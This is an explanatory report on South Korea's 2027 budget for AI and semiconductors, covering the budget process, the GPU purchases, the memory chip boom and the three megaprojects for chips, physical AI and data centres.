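# South Korea's 2027 budget for AI and semiconductors

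## The pledge, and how South Korea makes a budget

On 2 November 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, asked parliament to approve 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 amount (Yi 2026, *President highlights growth fund as he seeks parliamentary backing for record budget*). The plan also included 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a national AI model, a large general-purpose model built in South Korea with state support (Stan 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). Parliament passed an amended budget on 2 December.

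Lee's government proposed to spend a record 820.9 trillion won in 2027, including 21.3 trillion, or about 2.6 per cent, for AI and chips. That money covers AI in general and the "three megaprojects", a government programme for semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that senses and acts on its surroundings, as in robots and factories). Parliament's version of the whole budget came to 825 trillion won, or $621.4 billion, according to *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (The Korea Times, 2026).

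### The president, the ministry and the parties

Lee took office in June 2025 and heads the executive branch. Its Ministry of Planning and Budget, led by Park Hong-geun, drafts the budget. The finance ministry did this work until January 2026, when the government split that ministry in two.

The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, has one chamber of 300 seats. In late 2026, Lee's Democratic Party held 161 of them, and the People Power Party (PPP), the main conservative opposition, held 109. Small parties and independents held nearly all the rest. Under Article 49 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), more than half of all members must attend a vote, and a majority of those present must approve the decision. The Democratic Party could therefore pass a budget without any PPP votes.

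### From ministry requests to the vote

The fiscal year starts on 1 January, and the law sets the budget deadlines by counting back from that day. In the spring before, the budget ministry issues guidelines and the other ministries submit their requests. Over the summer, budget officials trim the requests and combine them into a budget proposal, which the cabinet then approves.

Article 54 of the constitution requires the executive to submit the budget bill at least 90 days before the year begins, or by 3 October. Ordinary law sets an earlier deadline of 120 days before, or 3 September. Some critics consider even that late. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Rushed Budget Bill Timeline to Be Advanced*, the budget is nearly final by early September, and PPP lawmakers have proposed amending the National Finance Act to bring the timetable forward.

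The ministry published the 2027 proposal on 1 September 2026. *South Korea proposes record $761b 2027 budget to supercharge AI investment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the proposal put spending 12.8 per cent above 2026, the largest yearly rise on record. It included the 21.3 trillion won, as *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reported that day. So the main number in Lee's speech to parliament two months later was already public. The speech is a regular step in the budget calendar, in which the government presents its budget to the full chamber and asks for approval.

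Each standing committee first reviews the spending in its own field. The Special Committee on Budget and Accounts starts from those reviews, and a subcommittee goes through the proposed cuts and increases. In 2024 the subcommittee was doing this on 18 November, about two weeks before the deadline, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Budget Deliberation Subcommittee of the National Assembly's Budget Committee* (2024).

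In 2026 an unrelated dispute over a law that set up a special prosecutor hindered the budget process. The PPP was protesting against the law, and its members on the judiciary committee had announced that they would stay away. On 12 November Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader in parliament, accused the PPP of boycotting committees and delaying the budget subcommittee (라, 2026, *국회 본회의 '불발'…민주 "국힘, 민생 도움 안 돼"*, iNews24).

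A smaller group, which keeps no minutes, takes up whatever the subcommittee cannot settle. After the 2026 vote, Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained about this practice and about the closed meeting between the two big parties' floor leaders that ended the process (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

After the parties reach a deal, government officials have to rewrite the budget bill line by line to match it before the vote, a job Koreans call "sheet work". On 2 December 2026 the parties had agreed by the morning, but 문 (2026), in *李, 내년 예산안 극적 합의에 "오랜만에 훈훈"*, expected the vote only close to midnight for this reason. Much the same happened a year earlier.

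### What parliament may change

South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, can cut the government's budget freely, but under Article 57 of the constitution it needs the executive's consent to increase any spending item or create a new one.

In the 2027 budget, parliament cut about 6.2 trillion won from the proposal and added about 10.3 trillion, for a net increase of 4.1 trillion. Lawmakers could make the cuts without the government's agreement, but they needed it for every addition. The Democratic Party was therefore negotiating with the government as well as the PPP on 1 December. It was asking the government for higher childcare payments and more money for vouchers that people spend at small shops, according to 라 (2026) in *예산안 시한 D-1…與 "합의 안 되도 기한 내 처리"*. The vice minister of planning and budget sat in on that afternoon's talks between the parties, according to 조 (2026) in *내년 예산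 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*.

The rule's effect depends on who holds the majority. An opposition that controls parliament can shrink a president's budget but cannot redirect the money to its own projects. The Democratic Party was in that position in December 2022 and raised the possibility of passing a reduced budget by itself, according to Lee Hyun-joo's *After the Advancement Act, 'Only Followed Twice'*. In 2026 the president's own party had the majority. It could expect the government to consider its requests for increases, and the PPP did not have the votes to force a cut.

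Parliament must also agree before the government issues bonds (Article 58), and only an Act of parliament can set the types and rates of taxes (Article 59). Lawmakers therefore vote on a set of tax bills alongside the budget.

### If the deadline passes

Article 54 of the constitution gives parliament until 30 days before the fiscal year to pass the budget, which means midnight on 2 December. Parliament met this deadline in 2014 for the first time in more than a decade, because a new rule had come into force.

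Under that rule, known as automatic referral, committees must finish their review by 30 November. If they do not, the government's original bill goes to the full chamber the next day, as The Asia Business Daily's *'Automatic Budget Proposal Submission Abolished' Passes National Assembly* explained. This stops a committee from holding up the budget, but the chamber still has to vote to pass it. Parliament has met the legal deadline for only four of thirteen budgets. It did so in 2014, 2020, 2025 and 2026, according to 이데일리's *국회선진화법 시행 이후 네 번째…예산안 법정시한 지킨 여야* (2026).

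Automatic referral favours the government because its own draft goes to the floor if talks fail. In November 2024 the Democratic Party, then in opposition but with a majority, led a vote of 171 to 101 to abolish the rule. The then finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, planned to recommend sending the bill back to parliament, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Sang-mok*. The rule survived, and two years later it worked in the Democratic Party's favour. On 1 December 2026 Han told the party's lawmakers that they would pass the budget on time with or without a deal with the PPP.

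Missing 2 December has no immediate effect on spending. The date that matters for that is 1 January. If there is still no budget by then, the government may spend in line with the previous year's budget, but only for three purposes under Article 54:

- running the agencies and facilities that exist under the constitution or by law
- making payments that the law obliges it to make
- continuing projects that parliament has already approved

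This stopgap is called a *junyesan* in Korean. As of December 2022, the government had never used one, according to Kim's *What Is the 'Junyesan' with the Possibility of Execution*. Under a *junyesan*, pensions and salaries would be paid as usual, but new programmes would have to wait. Much of what Lee proposed for AI and chips in 2027 was new or much larger than before.

### Terms used in the budget

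Total expenditure is all central government spending in a year from the general account, the special accounts and the funds. It excludes transfers between the government's own accounts, which would otherwise be counted twice. The 820.9 trillion and 825 trillion won figures are both for total expenditure.

The general account takes in most taxes and pays for everyday government work, such as police salaries. A special account sets money aside for one purpose. For example, the government proposed putting 2.6 trillion won for the chip industry into the semiconductor special account, which is new in 2027.

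A fund also has a set purpose, but it can build up money over many years. The National Pension Fund, for example, collects contributions from workers and pays them pensions decades later. A fund can therefore hold far more than it spends in a given year. The government planned to put 162.3 trillion won into its new Future Fund, which receives the extra tax revenue from the chip boom, but proposed only 45.4 trillion won of programme spending from the fund in 2027. Funds are also more flexible than accounts, because the government can change part of a fund's spending plan during the year without going back to parliament. The size of that part became one of the points in dispute in 2026.

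Parliament passes the main budget before the year begins. The 2026 budget set total expenditure at 727.9 trillion won and revenue at 675.2 trillion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Lee Jaemyung Administration Budget Set at 727.9 Trillion Won*. If needs change during the year, the executive can ask for a supplementary budget under Article 56. Lee asked parliament for one in June 2025 and again in April 2026.

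The distinction affects almost every comparison with "this year". The 12.8 per cent rise for 2027 compares the proposed budget of 820.9 trillion won with the 2026 main budget of 727.9 trillion. Supplementary budgets usually add spending, so a rise measured from the main budget tends to be bigger than one measured from the total the government was able to spend by December.

South Korea usually measures its deficit by the managed fiscal balance, which is revenue minus spending, excluding the surpluses of social security funds. In the 2026 main budget, revenue falls short of spending by 52.7 trillion won. That revenue includes pension contributions, which the state will one day have to pay out as pensions. The managed balance excludes the surplus from these contributions, so it shows a deficit larger than 52.7 trillion won.

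Potential growth is the rate at which an economy can grow over the long run without pushing up inflation. If an economy with potential growth of 2 per cent grows by 4 per cent year after year, firms run short of workers and machines, and prices climb. Lee presented the AI spending as a way to raise potential growth, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows bold investment in AI, future growth engines* (2026).

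### Memory chips

Memory chips store the data that processors calculate with. The two main kinds are DRAM, which holds whatever a computer is working on and loses it when the power is off, and flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. AI needs a lot of both, and fast DRAM above all. Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU can calculate only as fast as data arrives from memory. Chipmakers therefore make high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted right beside the GPU.

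The South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make more than half of the world's DRAM. CNA's *South Korea’s president vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) reported that AI demand has lifted the country's exports and the two companies' earnings. The money reaches the government mainly through corporate tax, which rises with the companies' profits.

The same link works in reverse when chip prices fall. One maker's standard memory chips can largely replace another's, so prices depend heavily on how many chips are on the market. New factories take years to build, so shortages and gluts follow each other. In 2023 a glut pushed SK hynix and Samsung's chip division into heavy losses. In the November speech, Lee told lawmakers that South Korea's tax revenues were "increasingly volatile".

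## June 2025 to spring 2026: the first AI budget and the start of the chip boom

Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, after parliament impeached Yoon Suk Yeol and the Constitutional Court removed him from office. That August, Lee's government published a five-year plan with 123 national tasks, according to a 2026 Japan Science and Technology Agency review of his science policy. Five of the tasks were about AI (김, 2026, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*). The first was to build an "AI highway", the government's name for the computing power, networks and data that AI developers need. The other four covered the use of AI across the economy, AI research and talent, public access and safety, and AI in government offices.

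South Korea aimed to become one of the world's top three countries in AI, alongside the United States and China. On 8 September 2025 Lee launched the National AI Strategy Committee, which he chairs, to coordinate the work. At the ceremony he called this aim "a core survival strategy", according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025).

Part of the programme predates Lee's presidency. In April 2025, under an acting president, the government planned to buy 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year for 1.46 trillion won and to open a national AI computing centre around 2027. *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025), a joint paper by several ministries, describes both projects. Lee kept them and added far more money.

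### The action plan for 2026 to 2028

The committee held more than 100 meetings over three months to draft its action plan. It finished the draft by November 2025, then briefed 330 organisations and took public comments. The final version, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Korea AI Action Plan"), came out in February 2026 and is also the government's official basic plan for AI.

It has 99 tasks, divided into 326 recommendations. The recommendations name the ministry responsible and usually a deadline. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for 121 of them, followed by the education ministry with 32. The tasks cover areas such as data centres, school lessons, medical records, culture and defence.

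Of the 326 recommendations, 266 were due by the end of 2026, including 81 by the end of March, within weeks of publication. Many of the early deadlines are for writing another plan. For example, the science ministry had until March to plan how to run GPUs, until June to survey how many the country had, and until December to decide who would get the government's share. At least 50,000 GPUs are due by the end of 2028.

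The committee wanted a national superintelligence institute to open by the end of 2026. By 2030 it wants South Korea to lead the world in physical AI and to raise its share of the world market for system chips, which process data rather than store it, from about 3 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The committee also judged that 50,000 GPUs would still be too few for a top-three country.

### The 2026 budget

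Lee presented his first main budget, for 2026, to parliament on 4 November 2025. The PPP did not attend the speech, according to The Asia Business Daily, which also printed the full text in *President Lee* (2025). Lee compared his AI highway to the motorways of Park Chung-hee, president in the 1960s and 1970s, and to the information networks that Kim Dae-jung built around 2000. He said that in the AI era, a country that is a day late falls a generation behind.

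The president asked for a total budget of 728 trillion won, including 10.1 trillion won for AI, which AJC's *South Korean president calls for aggressive AI spending in budget speech* (2025) converts to $6.9 billion. Of the AI money, 2.6 trillion won was for bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion won was for talent and infrastructure.

Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2025, at 727.9 trillion won. It had cut the AI money by 206.4 billion won, or 2 per cent, after opposition parties questioned some projects. That left 9.93 trillion won, a little under 1.4 per cent of total expenditure. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* (2025) gave this breakdown, in trillions of won:

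| Area | 2025 main budget | 2026 main budget |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development | 1.66 | about 3.0 |
| Adoption in industry, daily life and government | 0.55 | about 2.6 |
| GPUs, other infrastructure and research foundations | 0.26 | about 2.5 |
| Training people | 0.70 | about 1.4 |
| All AI spending | 3.26 | 9.93 |

The figures for the four areas do not quite add up to the totals. Infrastructure grew fastest, to about ten times its 2025 level, mostly because of the GPUs. The science ministry received 5.1 trillion won, about half of the AI budget, according to Digital Today (2026). The trade and industry ministry received 1.7 trillion won and the ministry for small businesses 0.9 trillion.

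Lee told parliament that AI spending would more than triple, which is correct relative to the 2025 main budget. But a supplementary budget, which paid for the first GPUs, had already raised AI spending during 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025) reported that Lee's proposal was 4.48 trillion won above that higher level. The 2025 figure was therefore about 5.66 trillion won by the end of the year, and the proposal was about 1.8 times as much.

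The 2026 figure of 9.93 trillion won is also hard to compare with the 2027 plan. The government described the 21.3 trillion won for 2027, which includes the three megaprojects, as nearly double the 2026 amount. It is more than double 9.93 trillion, so the government must have been using a larger 2026 total.

### What counted as AI

The government counted many kinds of spending as AI spending. The largest single purchase in its August 2025 proposal was 2.08 trillion won for 15,000 GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI, 35.3 Trillion Won for R&D* (2025). Another 900 billion won was for AX-Sprint 300 ("AX" is the Korean government's shorthand for AI transformation), a scheme to put AI into 300 everyday products. Examples included a mirror that analyses skin and a device that interprets a newborn's crying. Companies could get grants of 1 to 4 billion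 won per product.

Smaller sums included 61 billion won to raise the number of AI graduate schools from 19 to 24, 35.5 billion for AI in welfare services and 23.9 billion for AI in patrols and disaster response. The budget also included money for self-driving cars, crewless ships and AI chips that work inside a device rather than in a data centre.

Some of the published amounts cover several years. The plan for the device chips, for example, cost 997.3 billion won in total, but only 185 billion of that was for 2026, according to Bizhankook. The 6 trillion won that Lee promised for AI in robotics, cars, shipbuilding and other industries was spread over five years.

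The National Assembly Budget Office found duplication in the plans. Ten ministries shared AX-Sprint 300, and several were running the same kind of project separately. Two ministries had similar public data projects, and another two had similar medical AI projects. Critics also pointed out that the government wanted an institute for general-purpose AI but had not worked out its structure or cost.

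The Budget Office was also worried about exemptions from preliminary feasibility studies, which test whether a large public project is worth its cost before the government commits to it. Twenty new projects in the 2026 budget had an exemption, 14 of them related to AI. Bizhankook reported that officials justified most of the AI exemptions by classing the projects as research. The Budget Office found other projects that had not needed a study because the budget listed them under telecommunications, although they had more to do with small businesses or farming and fisheries.

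In March 2026 the science, industry and small-business ministries dealt with part of the overlap by putting their main industrial AI schemes into one joint notice, so that companies no longer had to check each ministry's programmes, according to Jin-ho Lee (2026) in Digital Today. This made applying simpler, but the exempted projects still did not have to undergo a feasibility study.

### The GPU purchases and the Nvidia agreement

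In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised 50,000 GPUs by 2028 and 200,000 by 2030, counting those of private companies, according to Financial News (2025). At the end of that month Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, agreed to supply up to 260,000 GPUs. In his November speech Lee said the 2026 purchase would bring the government to 35,000 ahead of schedule.

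Under the Nvidia agreement, the government, Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get 50,000 GPUs, Nam (2026) reported in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*. The remaining 60,000 would go to Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. The buyers still have to pay for the chips, but the promise of supply matters because for years companies around the world had wanted more of Nvidia's best chips than it could deliver.

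By November 2026 the government had received its first batch of 10,104 GPUs, made up of 7,848 Nvidia B200s and 2,256 older H200s. The vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said on 9 November that the 10,000 GPUs had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

Yet Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, citing a Korean news agency and its industry sources, reported that only 51.8 per cent of the chips were running in September. The government had assigned the chips to 215 projects, so Ryu may have meant that every chip had a user. Either way, a shortage of chips was not holding those projects back that month.

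The second purchase turned out smaller than planned. The 2026 budget allowed about 139 million won for each of 15,000 GPUs. In June 2026 the government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to provide 10,000 for about 2 trillion won, or some 200 million won each (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The order included Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which can perform 35 quadrillion calculations a second. Newer GPUs are faster as well as more expensive, so the government may not have lost any computing power. But the two purchases come to only about 20,000 GPUs, against Lee's target of 35,000.

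The Nvidia agreement came into doubt in November 2026, when the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Nvidia's Korean office told the science ministry that the company, not Huang personally, had made the commitments (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"*). Bae said the same day that Nvidia had confirmed it would supply up to 260,000 GPUs (The Korea Times, 2026, *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation*). Nam reported that industry observers still warned that some of the promises might have depended on Huang's word.

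The government expected to receive the rest of its own GPUs by early 2027. If that means all 50,000, it would have to receive about 40,000 in a few months. The ministry did not say how many of the companies' 210,000 GPUs had arrived.

### Why AI needs so much memory

GPUs are also the main reason for the memory boom. A large AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce each word of an answer, a GPU has to read many or all of these numbers from memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte. A B200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of memory, so it takes at least six B200s just to hold a model of that size.

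Long conversations need additional memory. While a model works through a text, the system stores intermediate results for each word in a KV cache, so the GPU doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each user needs a separate one. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need even larger caches because they work with long records of documents, code and earlier actions.

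SK hynix had 59 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron had about 20 per cent each, according to figures in the July 2026 issue of *나라경제*, a magazine of the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank. This memory uses far more silicon per unit of storage than ordinary DRAM. When the chipmakers moved production towards it, they had less capacity to make the memory used in phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and the price of that memory rose too.

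### Prices, exports and profits

Memory prices began to climb in spring 2025 and surged from the fourth quarter. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $1.35 in March 2025 to $9.30 in December, according to the market researcher TrendForce. This was an older type that manufacturers were phasing out, so its price rose more than most.

Global memory sales also rose, from $92.3 billion in 2023, during the glut, to $230 billion in 2025. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, expected sales of all chips to rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026. Memory has averaged about 24 per cent of the chip market over the past 50 years, but Lee Seung-woo, head of research at the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, expected its share to reach nearly half in 2026.

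South Korea exported $173.4 billion of semiconductors in 2025, or 24.4 per cent of all its exports. In the first five months of 2026 the country's trade surplus was $101.9 billion, more than in any previous full year. The economy grew by 1.8 per cent in the first quarter. The main share index, the KOSPI, had passed 4,000 by the time of Lee's speech in November 2025, and it briefly passed 9,000 in June 2026.

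SK hynix made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, twice as much as the year before, and Samsung Electronics made about 44 trillion. Lee Seung-woo ranked Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 fourth among all companies in the world, and SK hynix's seventh. These profits raised the government's tax revenue far above its forecasts.

Profits from the chip boom led to a dispute inside Samsung over who should share in them. A settlement in 2026 gave chip workers special bonuses for ten years, while staff in the appliance division each got shares worth about 6 million won. About 35,000 subcontracted workers on Samsung's sites got nothing from the settlement.

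Economists and analysts disagreed about how long the boom would last. Lee Seung-woo argued that it might be more than another cyclical upturn. Computer designers used to treat memory as a cost to keep down, he wrote, whereas in AI more memory directly improves what a system can do. He still expected new factories to increase supply and lower prices at some point. Micron and the Chinese company CXMT were already expanding. His argument is a good reason to expect higher demand over many years, but it does not rule out a bad year, which matters because the government budgets annually.

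### The semiconductor special act

In February 2026, with the boom under way, South Korea enacted a special act to support the chip industry. It came into force in August. Under the act, a committee chaired by the president sets chip policy and draws up a basic plan every five years. The act also allows the state to support factories, research and training, and to help with the electricity, water and roads that chip plants need.

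The act does not exempt chip researchers from the limit on working hours, an issue that had held up the bill for more than a year. South Korean law caps the working week at 40 hours plus 12 hours of overtime. The PPP and the chip companies wanted researchers to be able to work longer when a new product was close to completion, as engineers at foreign rivals do. Unions and much of the Democratic Party said that the law already allowed extra hours with official approval, and that other industries would soon demand the same exemption. Lee, then the party's leader, had seemed open to the exemption in February 2025, but the party decided against it. The two sides passed the financial support and left working hours for later talks.

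Ahn Hong-sang, who heads the semiconductor division at the trade ministry, gave two reasons in the same issue of *나라경제* for subsidising an industry with record profits: other governments pay their chipmakers large subsidies, and South Korea is weak in system chips, which make up about 60 per cent of the world market. The second reason is stronger because Samsung and SK hynix can pay for their own memory factories, while small design companies often cannot afford to develop a new chip. But Ahn acknowledged that six government programmes for system chips since 2010 had achieved little, partly because they did not match what industry needed.

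The ministry is trying again with a research programme of about 1 trillion won to develop ten Korean AI chips for cars, appliances, robots and weapons. This time it plans to involve from the start the companies that would buy the chips.

The act set up the semiconductor special account to pay for such support, so that chip projects need not compete with other spending in the general account. Parliament still votes on the amount every year. In the summer of 2026, the trade ministry expected the account to hold about 2 trillion won. By September, the government's proposal for 2027 had raised this to 2.6 trillion won.

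## June 2026: the three megaprojects

On 29 June 2026, President Lee presented the three megaprojects at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Samsung Electronics chairman Lee Jae-yong and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent SK Group, sat beside him and announced their companies' investment plans.

The government put the cost of the programme at 1,558 trillion won, or about $1 trillion at the time (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). It expects companies to pay most of this. It also wants the new factories and data centres outside the Seoul area, because about half of South Koreans and much of the chip industry are already there.

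### Semiconductors

The largest item is a new production base in Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces. Samsung and SK hynix each plan to spend 400 trillion won there on two memory chip factories, or fabs. The combined 800 trillion won is more than the entire 2026 national budget (Bae, 2026, *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*).

The government wants the first fab to start production in June 2030, when Lee's five-year term ends. The companies have committed less firmly. SK hynix will build in stages, depending on market demand and board approval, Reuters reported on the day of the briefing.

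The existing sites near Seoul will keep growing. Samsung and SK hynix plan ten fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul, and the presidential office said all ten would go ahead. SK hynix now intends to finish its last Yongin fab in 2033 instead of 2045, and the government wants to bring Samsung's last one forward by seven years. According to *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약* (안, 2026), the aim is to double the country's memory output within five years.

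The central Chungcheong region is to get 81 trillion won of high-bandwidth memory plants, mainly for packaging, the stage at which finished chips are stacked and connected. Samsung plans to spend 56 trillion won on such plants in Cheonan and Onyang. In the southeast, the government wants to develop suppliers of materials, parts and equipment. It also promised more than 30 trillion won over 15 years for newer products, such as next-generation memory, AI chips for devices and chips for weapons.

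### Physical AI

The action plan aims for world leadership in physical AI by 2030, and the government also wants South Korea to be among the top three countries in AI robots. The country's factories already use robots more intensively than almost any others in the world, but its robot makers and parts suppliers are weaker, according to *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026), a guide by Samil PwC, the accounting firm's Korean arm.

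The plan is to put at least 1,000 AI robots a year into factories and to have humanoid robots for ten industries on the market in 2028. An alliance of about 1,500 companies and other organisations will develop the factory robots. The government will also pay for research on three parts that South Korea mostly imports: robot hands, sensors, and the actuators that move a robot's joints.

Another obstacle is the lack of training data for robots. Language models can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of recordings showing how to weld a hull or pack a box. The government plans to produce such recordings in "data factories" for ten industries. It also wants a Korean foundation model for robots and 10,000 more robotics specialists within five years.

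Production would centre on Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the west coast. Hyundai Motor Group is investing there in a "robot foundry", a plant that builds robots for other companies. Around Daegu, the government will help makers of car and appliance parts switch to robot parts. One of the government's targets is to raise South Korea's share of the world humanoid market from 1 to 20 per cent, according to *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a Pusan National University summary (Lee, 2026).

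### AI data centres

Planners measure the size of an AI data centre by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Three companies plan to build 8.4 GW in the first phase, at the sites listed by Han (2026), in *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*:

| Company | Capacity | Location |
|---|---|---|
| SK | 5 GW | 2 GW in Daegu and North Gyeongsang; 1 GW each in Ulsan, the southwest and the central region |
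| GS | 2.4 GW | Gangwon, in the northeast |
| Naver | 1 GW | Sejong and elsewhere in the central region |

South Korea's data centres had a total capacity of 2.57 GW in 2026, according to Samil PwC, so the first phase alone would more than quadruple the total. SK plans another 10 GW by 2035.

The first phase would cost about 550 trillion won, and the two phases together more than 1,000 trillion. The companies do not have all of this money yet. SK Telecom, which leads SK Group's data centre projects, told regulators it was considering foreign capital and partners such as global technology companies.

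The schedule is also tight. Han said the first phase would be finished in 2029, but the government only expects construction to begin by the first half of 2028. If work started in June 2028, it would have to be finished within 18 months. Samil PwC described 2029 as the year the centres start to open in stages, which is more plausible.

### Three totals that are easy to confuse

Press reports gave very different figures for the programme. *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026), for example, valued it at nearly 5 quadrillion (5,000 trillion) won. That figure is close to the sum of everything Samsung and SK plan to invest in South Korea, including projects they had already announced.

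| Amount | What it covers | Who pays | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,558 trillion won | The three megaprojects | Mostly companies | Ten years or more, with no overall end date |
| About 4,755 trillion won | Samsung's and SK's long-term investment plans | The two groups and their partners | Differs by company; Samsung's runs to 2040 |
| 21.3 trillion won | Proposed public spending on AI and chips | The government | 2027 only |

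The first two amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Both include the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs, for example.

Samil PwC divided the 4,755 trillion won into 2,655 trillion for Samsung and 2,100 trillion for SK. Samsung's regulatory filing gave a lower figure, 2,450 trillion won from 2026 to 2040. Chey said SK would invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year over the next ten years. At 100 trillion a year, SK would need 21 years to spend 2,100 trillion.

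The government's total is not fully explained either. The amounts it announced for the southwestern fabs, the Chungcheong plants, the first data centres and chip research add up to 1,461 trillion won, 97 trillion less than the total. Physical AI is not among these items and may account for part of the difference.

The 1,558 trillion won covers a decade or more of spending by companies and the government. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 156 trillion a year, and the 21.3 trillion won that Lee requested for 2027 would be about 14 per cent of that. This is only a rough guide to the state's share of the programme, because the 21.3 trillion also pays for AI projects outside it.

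### Land, permits and finance

The state's main contribution is to let companies build quickly. It is supplying land, power lines and water, and it wants to cut the time needed to develop an industrial site from more than ten years to five or less. To do so, it would let permits, land purchases and design work proceed at the same time instead of one after another.

Much of this depends on a new law. The Democratic Party introduced bills for it on 20 and 21 October 2026, and the government hopes to designate the first special zones in the first half of 2027. iNews24 reported that companies in a zone could choose from about 320 exemptions, including shorter environmental assessments and looser limits on building size. They could also apply for exemptions not on the list.

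Companies can seek loans and equity investment from the 150 trillion won National Growth Fund, which supports strategic industries. The government designed it to provide long-term, low-interest funding, including for energy projects, according to Samil PwC's *새정부 출범 100일, 경제회복의 시동을 걸다* (2025). The government wants both this fund and the separate Future Fund to support the megaprojects. All the money in the National Growth Fund would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the southwestern fabs.

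In August the government also announced help for smaller companies, with a new fund of about 5 trillion won for chip designers and suppliers and another 5 trillion won in trade finance for suppliers that export.

Officials defend South Korea's chip subsidies by citing those of other countries, which the industry ministry put at 152 trillion won in China, 85 trillion in Japan and 80 trillion in the United States, according to Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026).

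### Electricity

The southwestern fabs will need 6.3 GW of electricity, and the first data centres more than 8 GW, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026). Yongin will need another 14.7 GW by 2041. The total is about 29 GW, or about 30 per cent of the country's peak demand of 97 GW in August 2024.

The southwest has a nuclear plant and a lot of solar and wind power. Kim Sung-whan, the climate and energy minister, argued that the region had been sending its electricity to the Seoul area because it had too few customers of its own (이, 2026, *기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"*). New fabs would use it locally. But fabs run day and night, so solar power alone cannot supply them. The government plans to add batteries and gas-fired plants, and to start delivering power to the Gwangju site at the end of 2028.

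Another problem with the minister's argument is that Yongin's supply plan also relies partly on power from the southwest, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성·SK 사장들, 빨리 추진돼 놀랐다"…靑, 광주 군공항 2028년 이전*. The region will therefore have to generate much more electricity to supply both sites. In July the government and the Democratic Party discussed new nuclear plants for the chip industry, according to 김 and 서 (2026) in *내년 세수 500조+α… 3대 메가프로젝트에 최우선 투입*. A reactor takes about a decade to plan and build, so it would come too late for the first southwestern fab.

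Power lines can take even longer. One high-voltage line in South Chungcheong opened in 2025, more than 12 years late, after disputes with residents and local authorities. The government wants to avoid such delays at Yongin by using spare capacity on existing lines and laying cables underground. For data centres, it will publish which large substations have room for new customers and speed up grid assessments outside the Seoul area. It also plans a special electricity tariff for data centres, as well as prices that differ by region, which could make it cheaper to build near power plants.

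In August a senior presidential official said that the government had checked the transmission plans and that all the lines would be ready on time. As recently as the start of July, the power and water plans for the southwest had been little more than a general direction, according to *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* (김, 2026), whereas Yongin's had taken at least two years to prepare.

### Water

Fabs rinse wafers with very pure water between production steps. The southwestern fabs will need 650,000 tonnes of water a day, and Yongin will need 1.5 million. The government promises to secure the southwestern supply by 2030 from treated wastewater and from the Dongbok, Juam and Naju dams.

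Dongbok and Juam also supply Gwangju's drinking water. During a long drought in 2022 and 2023, their levels fell so low that the city prepared to ration water. Treated wastewater is the safer source because it relies less on rainfall, so the risk from drought will depend on how much of the 650,000 tonnes it can provide.

### Workers and working hours

The government has set a target of 100,000 chip workers. Besides training them, it has to persuade more engineers to live farther from Seoul. Many prefer to live near the capital because they have more employers and schools to choose from there. The government plans to let companies lead the development of new towns that combine factories and laboratories with housing, schools and hospitals. It wants residents to be able to reach work within 30 minutes.

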